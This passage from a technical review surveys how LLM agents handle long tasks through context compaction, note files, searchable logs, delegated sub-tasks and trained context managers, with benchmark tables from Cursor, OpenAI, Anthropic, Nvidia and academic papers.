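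Because Composer writes its own summary at the end of the existing context, it can also reuse the KV cache. A separate summariser would have to process the whole history again.

One example of a hard problem is making the 1993 game Doom run on a simulated MIPS processor. An early version of Composer 2 solved it in 170 turns and at one point summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary recorded that the simulator used nonstandard numbers for system calls, which fixes had worked, and that the program still ended in an abort routine without drawing a picture. It also listed what to try next. An agent would need many steps to rediscover facts like these.

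These are Cursor's own results on its own product. The benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor's engineering team that outsiders can't run, and the Doom run is a single success chosen as an illustration. Cursor compared a trained model given a short request with a long written instruction, so the results don't separate the effect of training the summaries from the effect of training the agent to continue from them.

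OpenAI made a similar move in November 2025, when *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. It scored 77.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 73.7 and 52.8 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex. But the new model also used a higher reasoning setting, and OpenAI gives no scores with compaction switched off, so the announcement doesn't show how much the training contributed. It is still good evidence that a leading laboratory found such training worthwhile. Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL is also part of the RL used for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

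### New skill or elicitation

Trained agents beat their own starting models in the same harness, as one would expect if training gets around the limit. GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 points on SWE-bench, and Qwen3.5-4B gained 22 on research questions. But part of any such gain comes from ordinary RL making the agent better at programming or searching. A fairer baseline is an ordinarily trained agent that compacts at test time. CompactionRL's lead over that baseline on SWE-bench shrinks to 3.9 points for GLM-4.5-Air, though it is 7.8 for Flash.

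Several findings suggest that the models could already summarise quite well. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The ordinarily trained model's summaries averaged 3.30 and the CompactionRL model's averaged 3.52, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.42. The improvement was mainly in reliability, as the share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2 to 11.9 percent. The training used only 1,405 tasks, and the model wrote 442 million tokens in 23 hours on 64 chips. Such brief training is more likely to have adjusted an existing ability than to have built a new one, but an adjustment can still determine whether a long task succeeds when one bad summary would ruin it.

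Training also did not push summaries towards one style. They grew longer in CompactionRL, while Composer's were much shorter than those produced with the tuned instruction, and RECAP shortened them on research questions but not on software tasks. The models probably learned which details matter for a particular kind of task and how to resume from them. Learning this depends on the agent being able to do the task at all. In a case study with a 4-billion-parameter model, *ACM* (2026) found that context management had a measurable effect only once the agent was strong enough to sustain long attempts.

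The best evidence that training does more than elicit abilities the model already had comes from Cursor. Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during RL, and Cursor concludes that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. But the model practised every aspect of programming during that run, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training compaction. To measure that effect, researchers could give the starting model the same harness and many attempts, then count the tasks it never solves but the trained model does. SUPO, CompactionRL and RECAP report only single-attempt accuracy.

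The three also don't test whether the base model's context extension still matters after compaction training. That would take two versions of one model, extended to different context lengths and then trained with identical compaction. The compacted training rollouts in SUPO and RECAP totaled at most 192K and 128K tokens respectively, which the starting models could already read in a single window. SUPO's test with 24 windows allowed about 1.5 million tokens, but the score rose by only one point after the twelfth window. It's unclear whether the agent ran out of useful things to find or its summaries stopped preserving enough information.

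## Notes, searchable history and delegated sub-tasks

When an agent compacts its history, it loses whatever the summary leaves out. It can instead keep the original text outside its context, in a file or a program's memory, and load only what it needs for the next step. The window still limits how much the agent can consider at once, but a detail that looked unimportant at step 50 is available at step 500. The agent then has to realise it needs the detail and find it.

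### Notes in files

MemGPT (Packer and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tiered memory that moves information in and out of a fixed context window. An operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk in much the same way.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a memory tool and context editing in September 2025. The memory tool lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. Claude issues the commands, but the developer's program carries them out, and Anthropic warns that the program must reject any path outside that directory. Context editing removes old tool results as the context approaches its limit and leaves the rest of the conversation in place.

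In Anthropic's internal test of web research, context editing alone improved performance by 29 percent, and context editing and the memory tool together improved it by 39 percent. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8 percent over context editing alone. In a second test, with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exhausted their context. Anthropic did not report the underlying scores or a result for the memory tool alone.

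Clearing early text also forces the server to recompute everything that follows, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to clear a large amount at a time.

Some models benefit more from files than others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that persistent files improved the model's play in Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Without the scores, the gains could be 3 and 1 percent or 60 and 20 percent. A stronger player probably has more useful things to write down, so the comparison doesn't show that training taught Fable 5 to keep better notes.

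### Keeping the full record

Coding agents often keep a progress file in the project folder that lists what they have finished, what failed and what comes next. Fox and colleagues measured how much a coding agent's own files help it, though in puzzle games rather than software projects. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, where the agent has to work out the rules by playing. If a level takes the agent *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. An agent that needs 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores 25 percent.

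The basic agent ran in Codex with a context of up to about 250,000 tokens and could write any files. PRO-LONG adds a log. After every action, the harness appends the action, the agent's plan, the score and the new board to a text file, which the agent can search with ordinary text tools or Python programs. In one game the log grew past 320,000 lines. The table gives GPT-5.5's average scores on the 25 public games, with 95 percent confidence intervals of two to four points either way.

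| | Agent's own files kept | Own files deleted after every call |
|---|---|---|
| Without the log | 24.0 | 19.9 |
| With the log | 41.2 | 40.7 |

The log added 17 to 21 points, while the agent's own files added about four points without the log and almost nothing with it. An agent that takes notes has to decide in advance what will matter, which is how MemAgent lost a fact it later needed. With a complete log, the agent can wait until it has a question to decide what is relevant.

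The log is of little use to an agent that can't search it well. With the full log but only a tool for reading files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1. Text search raised the score to 27.2, Python to 38.3, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2. Python helped with more than retrieval. In a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time, the agent programmed its own model of the rules and used it to find routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100 percent in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2 percent for the agent without the log. In games where the current board largely reveals the rules, the log made little difference.

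The log also made the size of the context less important. When Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which Codex compacts from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens, the agent with the log scored 44.3, slightly above its earlier 41.2, while the agent without it got steadily worse. With Kimi K3, a cut from a million tokens to 100,000 changed the score by at most 0.3 points with the log and lowered it by more than five points without it. The researchers ran the smaller settings only once each, but the results fit the idea that good access to an archive can replace a larger window. Fox and colleagues did no training, so the skill came from models that already knew how to search files and write programs.

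They also had agents play five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. In the first game, GPT-5.6 did only slightly better with the log than without it. Over five games, its best score averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without, which suggests that it learned from the record of its earlier deaths.

### Searchable windows in Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar scheme in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the summary made at each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. These losses add up over repeated summaries. If a detail has a 95 percent chance of being kept in each summary, its chance of remaining after ten is about 60 percent.

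In the new scheme, the model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to rewrite them into a single summary each time. It can also search earlier windows, including old messages and tool outputs, for anything missing from the notes. Only the instructions, notes, recent steps and search results have to fit into the current window. The model can recover the rest by searching, but only if it recognizes that it needs to.

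OpenAI launched this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. It published no scores comparing results with the feature on and off, and didn't say whether Astra had been trained specifically to use the feature.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The harness can greatly change a score even when the model stays the same. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best scores on an unpublished set of games were 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The first run used maximum reasoning effort and the second used high effort, but the gap is also large at equal effort.

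| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Several things differ between the two harnesses, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the standard harness as it was in July. After each action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at every turn, even when its window had plenty of room. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth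 as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change.

OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the standard harness is unfamiliar to them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's model plays under the same minimal conditions. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the difference is clearly due to elicitation. The model could already solve nearly all of the games, but it often failed when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning.

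### Training a model to take notes

Notes and archives help only if the model uses them. Zhang and colleagues built MEMENTO (another 2026 paper uses the same name), an agent that answers questions about books. The agent can search a book by meaning or by exact words, read any range of lines, and write notes at any time. When its context fills up, the harness removes everything except the task and the notes. In the version used for testing, it also keeps the steps since the latest note.

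Reinforcement learning (RL) alone didn't teach Qwen3-8B to use this system. The untrained model rarely wrote usable notes, so RL had almost no successful examples to reinforce, and within 20 training steps the agent had nearly stopped using more than one context window per task. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3 answer questions in the same harness, then insert the notes it should have written into its successful attempts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of these attempts before starting RL.

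The RL reward combined a correct answer, valid notes and accurate stated confidence. If the model gives confidence *p*, and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence part is proportional to 1 − (*Y* − *p*)². A model that states 90 percent confidence scores 0.99 before scaling when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong. At test time, the agent returns to an earlier note and tries again if its confidence in an answer is low.

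| Percentage correct | One window | Several windows with notes | With retries as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 29.6 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 34.4 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

Most of the improvement from training appears even in a single window, where the agent can't carry notes forward. Training raised the single-window score by 29 points, presumably by making the model better at searching and answering. Letting the agent continue with notes added 8.3 points for the trained model and 3.0 for the untrained one. RL helped note-taking mainly by making the habit reliable once fine-tuning had introduced it. In versions trained without the confidence reward, fine-tuning followed by RL reached 66.3 percent, compared with 57.5 for RL alone and 42.4 for fine-tuning alone.

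The agent can search the book again if its notes omit something, but it can't recover reasoning it has discarded. Training covered at most three windows per question, and Zhang and colleagues tested only questions about books, so it's unclear whether the skill would carry over to a long programming task.

### Delegating sub-tasks

An agent can also keep its context small by doing part of the work in a separate context. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent two extra tools. With "branch", the agent writes instructions for a sub-task and starts on it with the main thread still in its context. With "return", it writes a message about the outcome, and the harness removes the branch's other steps. In one research task, four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

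The main thread and the current branch have to fit into the window together, but finished branches take up only as much room as their messages. Because a branch begins with the same text as the main thread, the server can reuse the cache and roll it back when the branch ends. The agent can't reopen a finished branch, so if the message left out a web page's address, the agent has to search for the page again.

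Sun and colleagues trained the agent with FoldGRPO, a version of GRPO that adds penalties for particular tokens:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half of the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for every token in a branch that strays from its sub-task, as judged by a small model, GPT-5-nano
- −1 for every token in a turn with a failed tool call

With *R* equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *Q* the penalty, a token's advantage is

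(clip(*R* + *Q*, 0, 1) − average *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

If four of eight attempts succeed, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. In a successful attempt, an ordinary token gets an advantage of 1, and a token in a branch that strayed gets 0.6. A token in an overfull main thread gets −1, so training makes it less likely even though the attempt succeeded. Tokens in failed attempts get −1 with or without a penalty, because the reward can't fall below zero, so the penalties only affect what the model learns from successful attempts.

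The base model was Seed-OSS-36B. The folding agent had a window of 32,768 tokens and up to ten branches, for a total of 327,680 tokens. The researchers compared it with an agent that kept its full history in a single window of that total size, and with one that wrote summaries.

| Agent | Active context | Research, before RL | Research, after RL | Software, before RL | Software, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
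| Full history | 32K | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Full history | 327K | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32K | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding, ordinary GRPO | 32K | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32K | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before RL, the folding agent scored about six points lower than the full-history agent on both tests. After RL, it scored eight points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, with a tenth of the active context. The same training improved the full-history agent by only 6.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 and 8.8 for folding. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions here, so the eight-point lead is 12 questions and could partly be luck. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 500.

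The penalties changed how the agent worked. On the research test, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy, but the agent's main thread grew from about 12,200 to 22,300 tokens, and the share of attempts it finished within the limit fell from 81 to 74 percent. With FoldGRPO, the main thread shrank to 7,800 tokens and the share rose to 94 percent. So the agent learned to search better from the final-answer reward, but it needed the extra rewards to learn to divide the work. The FoldGRPO agent also made 19 tool calls per question, up from 13 before training, and these extra calls probably account for part of its gain.

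Sun and colleagues tested longer tasks by joining up to 50 easy questions into one. On the largest of these, the trained agent used 33 branches on average, although it had never used more than ten in training. A task whose parts affect each other would be a harder test, because these questions are independent and therefore ideal for delegation.

### Recursive Language Models

A folding agent still reads each document directly, but *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps even the user's input out of the main model's context. The harness stores it as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that can search the text, split it and call a language model on any of the pieces. Only a short extract of what the code prints goes back into the main context.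 The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one request.

This suits the aggregation tasks that attention handles badly. To count complaints among 5,000 customer messages, the model can write a loop that sends each message to a sub-call, stores the label and adds up the results. It could also check a contract for contradictions by using a sub-call to compare each pair of clauses. A contract with 200 clauses would take 19,900 calls, but each call would contain only two clauses.

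The table shows results for GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 input tokens. GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent that was given the input in a file.

| Method | Code questions, 23K–4.2M tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M–11M | OOLONG, 131K | OOLONG-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
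| Recursive method, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive method, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For research questions over 1,000 documents, which contain up to 40 times more text than fits in the window, it was enough to store the input where the model could search it. OpenCode did as well as the recursive method on these questions. Sub-calls helped on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. That input fits easily into GPT-5's window, yet the model scored almost zero when it read the text directly. The task was hard because of the amount of work involved, which a larger window wouldn't reduce. The size of the gaps between methods is uncertain because the test has only 20 questions and the compaction baseline used a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, to write its summaries.

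The method also depends on how well the model programs. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and the errors multiplied when sub-calls could make their own sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder's score on code questions fell from 66.0 with no sub-calls to 44.0 with three levels.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from the larger Qwen3-Coder, which raised its scores in the recursive harness by a median of 28 percent. In a separate experiment, they used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MRCR problems with two needles in 64,000 tokens, and the improvement carried over to problems with eight needles in a million tokens. The input was 16 times longer than in training, but the model didn't have to read 16 times as much at once, because a program that finds and counts poems works the same way on a longer text. The improvement was therefore in the model's ability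 to write and run such programs.

### Training a separate manager

In most of these experiments, training changes both the agent's skill at the task and its handling of context. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* by keeping the agent's weights fixed. Their system, AdaCoM, puts a second model between the agent and its history. Before each step, this second model can rewrite, merge or delete any messages, and the agent sees only the edited version.

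The manager is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It first learned the editing format from examples by larger models, then was trained with RL that rewarded correct final answers from the agent. It lost reward if the context grew too long or the agent repeated a tool call, and gained reward if the agent's next search found a document labeled as important in the benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the same 150-question BrowseComp-Plus test, averaged over three runs, and the agent's average context length with each trained manager.

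| Agent | Full history | Untrained manager | Manager trained only to summarise | AdaCoM | Tokens kept by AdaCoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |
| Average | 24.2 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 33.6 | |

Since the agents didn't change, they must already have been able to use a better context. Producing that context did require training, because the untrained manager made results slightly worse on average. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the initial examples. The manager may also help the agent plan as well as remember, since it often writes out unresolved requirements, current leads and rejected candidates.

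The managers learned to keep more text for agents that did better with their full history. Yi and colleagues take this as a sign that each agent has its own effective context length, beyond which more raw text hurts performance. Four agents are too few to establish this, but a manager trained for one agent also helped another in 23 of 28 pairings. It usually worked best when the two agents had similar baseline scores.

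AdaCoM keeps no archive, so the agent has to repeat a search if the manager deletes something it needs. The manager also has to read the whole current context, and its input limit was 32,768 tokens. The experiment shows that a cleaner context helps an agent well before its window is full, but each question allowed at most 35 steps, so it doesn't test work that runs far beyond the window.

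## Which models can manage their context without being trained to

Many of the trained agents described so far started from models that could already summarise fairly well. CompactionRL's two GLM models, for example, gained two to three points on SWE-bench from compaction before any RL. If a model manages its context well as soon as it has a suitable tool and a short instruction, RL mostly refines an ability the model already had. Several studies from 2026 test this by letting models control their own history without further training.

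### Nvidia's comparison of four models

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compares two ways of deciding when to compact. In the first, the harness summarises the history once it fills 80 percent of the context budget, but keeps the original instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the second, the model can replace any range of events with its own summary and can retrieve the originals from an archive. The model is told how full its context is, warned near the limit, and instructed to consider compacting only above 85 percent.

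The researchers tested budgets from 8K to 512K tokens, using small budgets to imitate longer tasks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal finances that require reading many documents. On this benchmark, with a 32K budget, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21 percent when the harness compacted its context and 56 percent when it managed its own. Kimi K3 improved only from 41 to 43 percent at that budget, but it processed 41 percent fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own context than with the harness at small budgets. The differences shrank as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions, the differences were small and appeared only at the smallest budgets, probably because those tasks need less context.

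GPT's gain of 35 points is far too large to be chance on 90 questions, but some of it may come from a poor baseline. Under the harness's fixed rule, GPT scored half as much as Kimi at the same budget. The ten recent events that the rule keeps can include several long documents, which would leave little room in 32K tokens. A model that chooses what to remove can remove those documents first.

GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek used the tool to compact their context in 42 to 53 percent of tasks, and Opus did so in 4 percent. A typical compaction by GPT shrank the next request by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the others. GPT went back to the archive after 19 percent of its compactions, compared with 7 percent for Kimi and 3 percent for DeepSeek. When the 64K budget was nearly full, Opus usually gave an answer and stopped, while the other models usually compacted and carried on.

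### When models choose to compact

Opus's 4 percent depends heavily on the prompt, so it may not reflect a missing ability. When Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction to wait until 85 percent, Opus compacted regularly and very early, typically with 16 percent of a 128K budget in use. Kimi's first compaction at 128K moved from 84 to 29 percent of the budget, and DeepSeek's at 256K moved from 83 to 40 percent. GPT's timing changed less.

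Compacting this early can throw away useful text while there is still plenty of room. Without the timing instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points below the harness-driven baseline at budgets of 128K and above. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may have caused the habit, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long rollouts during RL. A model that writes good summaries may therefore still need to be told when to write them.

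Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that wording matters. In *Context Language Models*, they gave models their context as a file that the models could edit with ordinary commands. Adding a single sentence was enough to change when a model compacted its context or to make it save a backup first. On a synthetic test of context management, improving the written instructions over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 35.9 points without changing any weights.

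### Seven models in one harness

*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same two tools and one paragraph of guidance. One tool replaces a long stretch of history with a summary, and the other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The guidance was to compact the context after finishing a substantial piece of work, and to preserve facts and standing instructions from the user.

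Each test session had 101 to 115 turns of programming exercises and scientific coding problems, in which later steps used functions from earlier ones. The researchers also planted facts and asked about them up to 90 turns later. For some of these facts, they had the agent print a file and then deleted the file, so only the conversation contained the answer. The table compares sessions with the tools to sessions in which the history kept growing. It covers three sessions per model and counts only the 80 solvable scientific steps, because nearly everything else was too easy to show differences between the models.

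| Model | Compactions | Steps solved with tools | Without tools | Cost per session with tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 77 | 80 | $4.80 | $8.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 71 | 72 | $5.03 | $7.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 71 | 76 | $31.61 | $60.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 70 | 69 | $19.46 | $19.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 65 | 73 | $4.50 | $5.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 50 | 49 | $2.71 | $2.72 |
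| Muse Wonder | 0 | 53 | 56 | $17.16 | $14.35 |

Opus 5.5, which rarely used the tool in Nvidia's harness, compacted its context three or four times in every session here, always between tasks. Its context stayed at or below 80,000 tokens, compared with about 244,000 without the tools. How often a model uses a context tool is therefore a poor measure of whether it can use one.

Every model with the tools still answered all the questions about planted facts. Small differences in the number of steps mean little with three sessions per model. Sonnet, for example, lost eight steps even though it compacted in only one session. In harder sessions with repository repairs and terminal tasks, Opus solved 39 of 51 scored items with the tools and 35 without, Sol solved 37 with and 34 without, and Fable solved 31 with and 35 without.

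These sessions fit in a million-token window, so they test whether self-management does harm more than whether it lets an agent work past its context limit. One longer session of 212 turns produced about 1.5 million tokens of raw history. Opus compacted its context eleven times, never had more than 96,000 tokens in context, and got 98.6 percent of the scored questions right. Claude Code, with its ordinary compaction at a fixed threshold, got 98.1 percent. Most of the exercises were independent, which makes this an easier test than one large project.

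### Why edits can cost more than they save

If a model replaces tokens 10,000 to 40,000 of a 60,000-token history with a 1,000-token summary, the new context has 31,000 tokens, but the server can reuse only the first 10,000 from its cache. It has to process the remaining 21,000 as fresh input, as it does after a harness clears old tool results. Fresh input costs 10 to 40 times as much as cached input on the price lists Busch and colleagues used, so Haiku's frequent small edits saved almost no money.

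Devoto and colleagues also tried keeping the old keys and values for the unchanged text after an edit. This cut the computation for reading input by 4 to 15 percent per request and had no measurable effect on accuracy, at least with Qwen3.6-27B. The method is an approximation because the retained entries still contain some information from the text that the model removed.

### Open models and the problem of timing

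Smaller and older models need more help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tested seven open models on mathematics or web research. Some models used a summarising tool at bad moments when given no guidance, and others hardly used it. The researchers' method, SelfCompact, interrupts the model at regular intervals with a checklist for deciding whether to compact. For instance, the model should compact if it has finished a sub-task, but not if it is in the middle of a derivation. It also has to quote evidence from its own work.

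On three research benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6 percent without compaction, 41.5 with compaction at a fixed threshold, 41.0 with the tool alone and 46.4 with the checklist. The weights were the same throughout, so the model could already apply the criteria but didn't do so until it was asked.

The mathematics results show how much a badly timed summary can reduce accuracy. When Qwen3-4B compacted at fixed intervals on olympiad problems, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4 to 52.9 percent. No real agent could follow that rule, because it requires the answer key, but SelfCompact reached 45.5 percent.

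Models may manage their context poorly partly because they don't know how large it is. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026), four models estimated the number of tokens in their context, with typical errors of 43 to 84 percent. The paper proposes VISTA, which lists the size and age of every block of history and lets the agent archive and recover blocks. On 75 long office-style tasks, VISTA raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 22.7 to 50.7 percent. With the same archive but no list of sizes, the rate was 37.3 percent. A harness can count tokens exactly, so there is little reason to train a model to estimate the count.

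RL can add to the gains from a good interface such as VISTA. Qwen3-8B scored 13.3 percent on BrowseComp-Plus with an ordinary harness, 20.0 percent with VISTA, and 31.3 percent with VISTA after RL on questions from the same benchmark. After RL on a different set of tasks, it scored only 21.3 percent. Much of the gain from RL was therefore specific to the kind of task the model was trained on, and may not reflect a general skill at managing context.

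### Rewriting the memory at every step

*Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which the agent can't choose when to compact. It writes a new memory with every action, and its next request contains only the task, that memory and the latest observation. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of four models did worse than with their full history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 42.7 to 31.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.4 to 40.4 and GLM-5 from 34.8 to 29.2. Kimi K3 went from 62.9 to 64.0, a difference of one task.

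With full history, the largest request in a typical task was under 18,000 tokens, so the agents had no need to forget anything. The experiment therefore measures the harm from forcing them to forget when forgetting doesn't improve accuracy. It still shows that, without training, these models often left out something they needed.

Hoy and colleagues then trained smaller models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Endless Terminals, a set of command-line tasks. They trained one version with GRPO alone and another with GRPO plus a signal from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy had access to the full history and scored each action the trained model took from memory. RECAP makes a similar comparison with the full history.

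| Percentage of tasks solved | Qwen3-4B, shop | Qwen3-8B, shop | Qwen3-8B, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 3.9 | 16.4 | 20.3 |
| Full history, after RL | 81.3 | 82.8 | 35.3 |
| Memory only, untrained | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Memory only, after RL | 32.8 | 32.8 | 29.0 |
| Memory only, after RL with the extra signal | 86.7 | 77.3 | 32.0 |

The model's score rose from 0.8 to 86.7 percent, but it also rose from 3.9 to 81.3 percent with the whole history in view, so most of what the model learned was how to use the shop. With GRPO alone, the 4-billion-parameter model almost stopped updating its memory, changing it on only 13 percent of turns. With the extra signal, it updated its memory on every turn. That signal came from the model's own starting weights, not from a stronger teacher. The trained scores are probably somewhat too high because they are the best of several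 checkpoints on the test tasks themselves.

### How strong a model has to be

Training can't improve context management in an agent that stops before its context fills. *ACM* reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended every BrowseComp-Plus attempt after two turns and answered 3.4 percent of questions correctly. Qwen3.5-9B continued for 19 turns on average and answered 57.3 percent correctly. In one attempt, the smaller model had used 23,000 of its 131,000 tokens and wrote that it had room for more searches. It then wrote that it couldn't do real searches, and guessed an answer.

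Parameter count doesn't explain the difference, since RECAP's starting model is just as small and did far better on BrowseComp-Plus before any training. Stronger models do seem able to use more freedom, though. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B did better when it edited its context freely than when it used a standard summarising harness. Qwen3.5-9B did worse, scoring 28.8 percent with free editing and 34.7 percent with the harness. After RL, it scored 42.5 percent with free editing and 42.1 percent with the harness.

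*ACM* also has some of the most direct evidence on elicitation. Its context tools alone raised Qwen3.5-9B from 57.0 to 63.5 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, and training raised it further to 72.7. The share of questions the model solved at least once in four attempts rose only modestly, while the share it solved in all four rose substantially, so greater reliability explains much of the gain. But four attempts are few, and the model was trained by distillation from a 397-billion-parameter model, so it could have learned new skills as well.

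### Chains of reasoning that survive deletion

RL needs some successes to reinforce. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent if one in ten succeeds. RL alone failed for the book-reading agent MEMENTO because too few of its attempts succeeded.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, found that some models can already do mathematical reasoning when most of their earlier reasoning is periodically deleted. Their harness lets a model reason for 8,000 tokens, then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000 or so. The model continues from there, and after five chunks it has written about 24,000 tokens. Without any training for this, R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept most of their usual accuracy.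 The much larger GPT-OSS 120B also did well, including on programming tasks and crosswords.

RL then built on what the 1.5-billion-parameter model could already do. The model learned to put what it needed near the end of each chunk, and it matched or beat a version trained with all 24,000 tokens in context. Further training extended its reasoning to up to 96,000 tokens. An agent's history is harder to manage this way, because a long derivation tends to restate its latest results, while a file that an agent read 50 steps ago may not appear again.

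### Why released models are a poor test of pretraining

Xu and colleagues argue that models learn to manage their context in pretraining, from text in which people take notes, look things up and reorganise what they know. This is plausible, but none of these experiments can test it, because every model in them had been through further training after pretraining, and "untrained" here means only that the researchers did no training of their own.

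The later training of commercial models may well have included context management. OpenAI has trained Codex models to work across compactions since 2025, and GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier windows. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that such training helps explain GPT-6.1 Sol's results, but they don't know how any of their four models was trained. Even the R1-Distill models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Good performance without extra training therefore can't be credited to pretraining, and a model that ignores the tools may be able to use them but not be in the habit of doing so.

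### The missing experiment

A decisive test would start from a model whose developers have published its training data and its checkpoints. It could run as follows:

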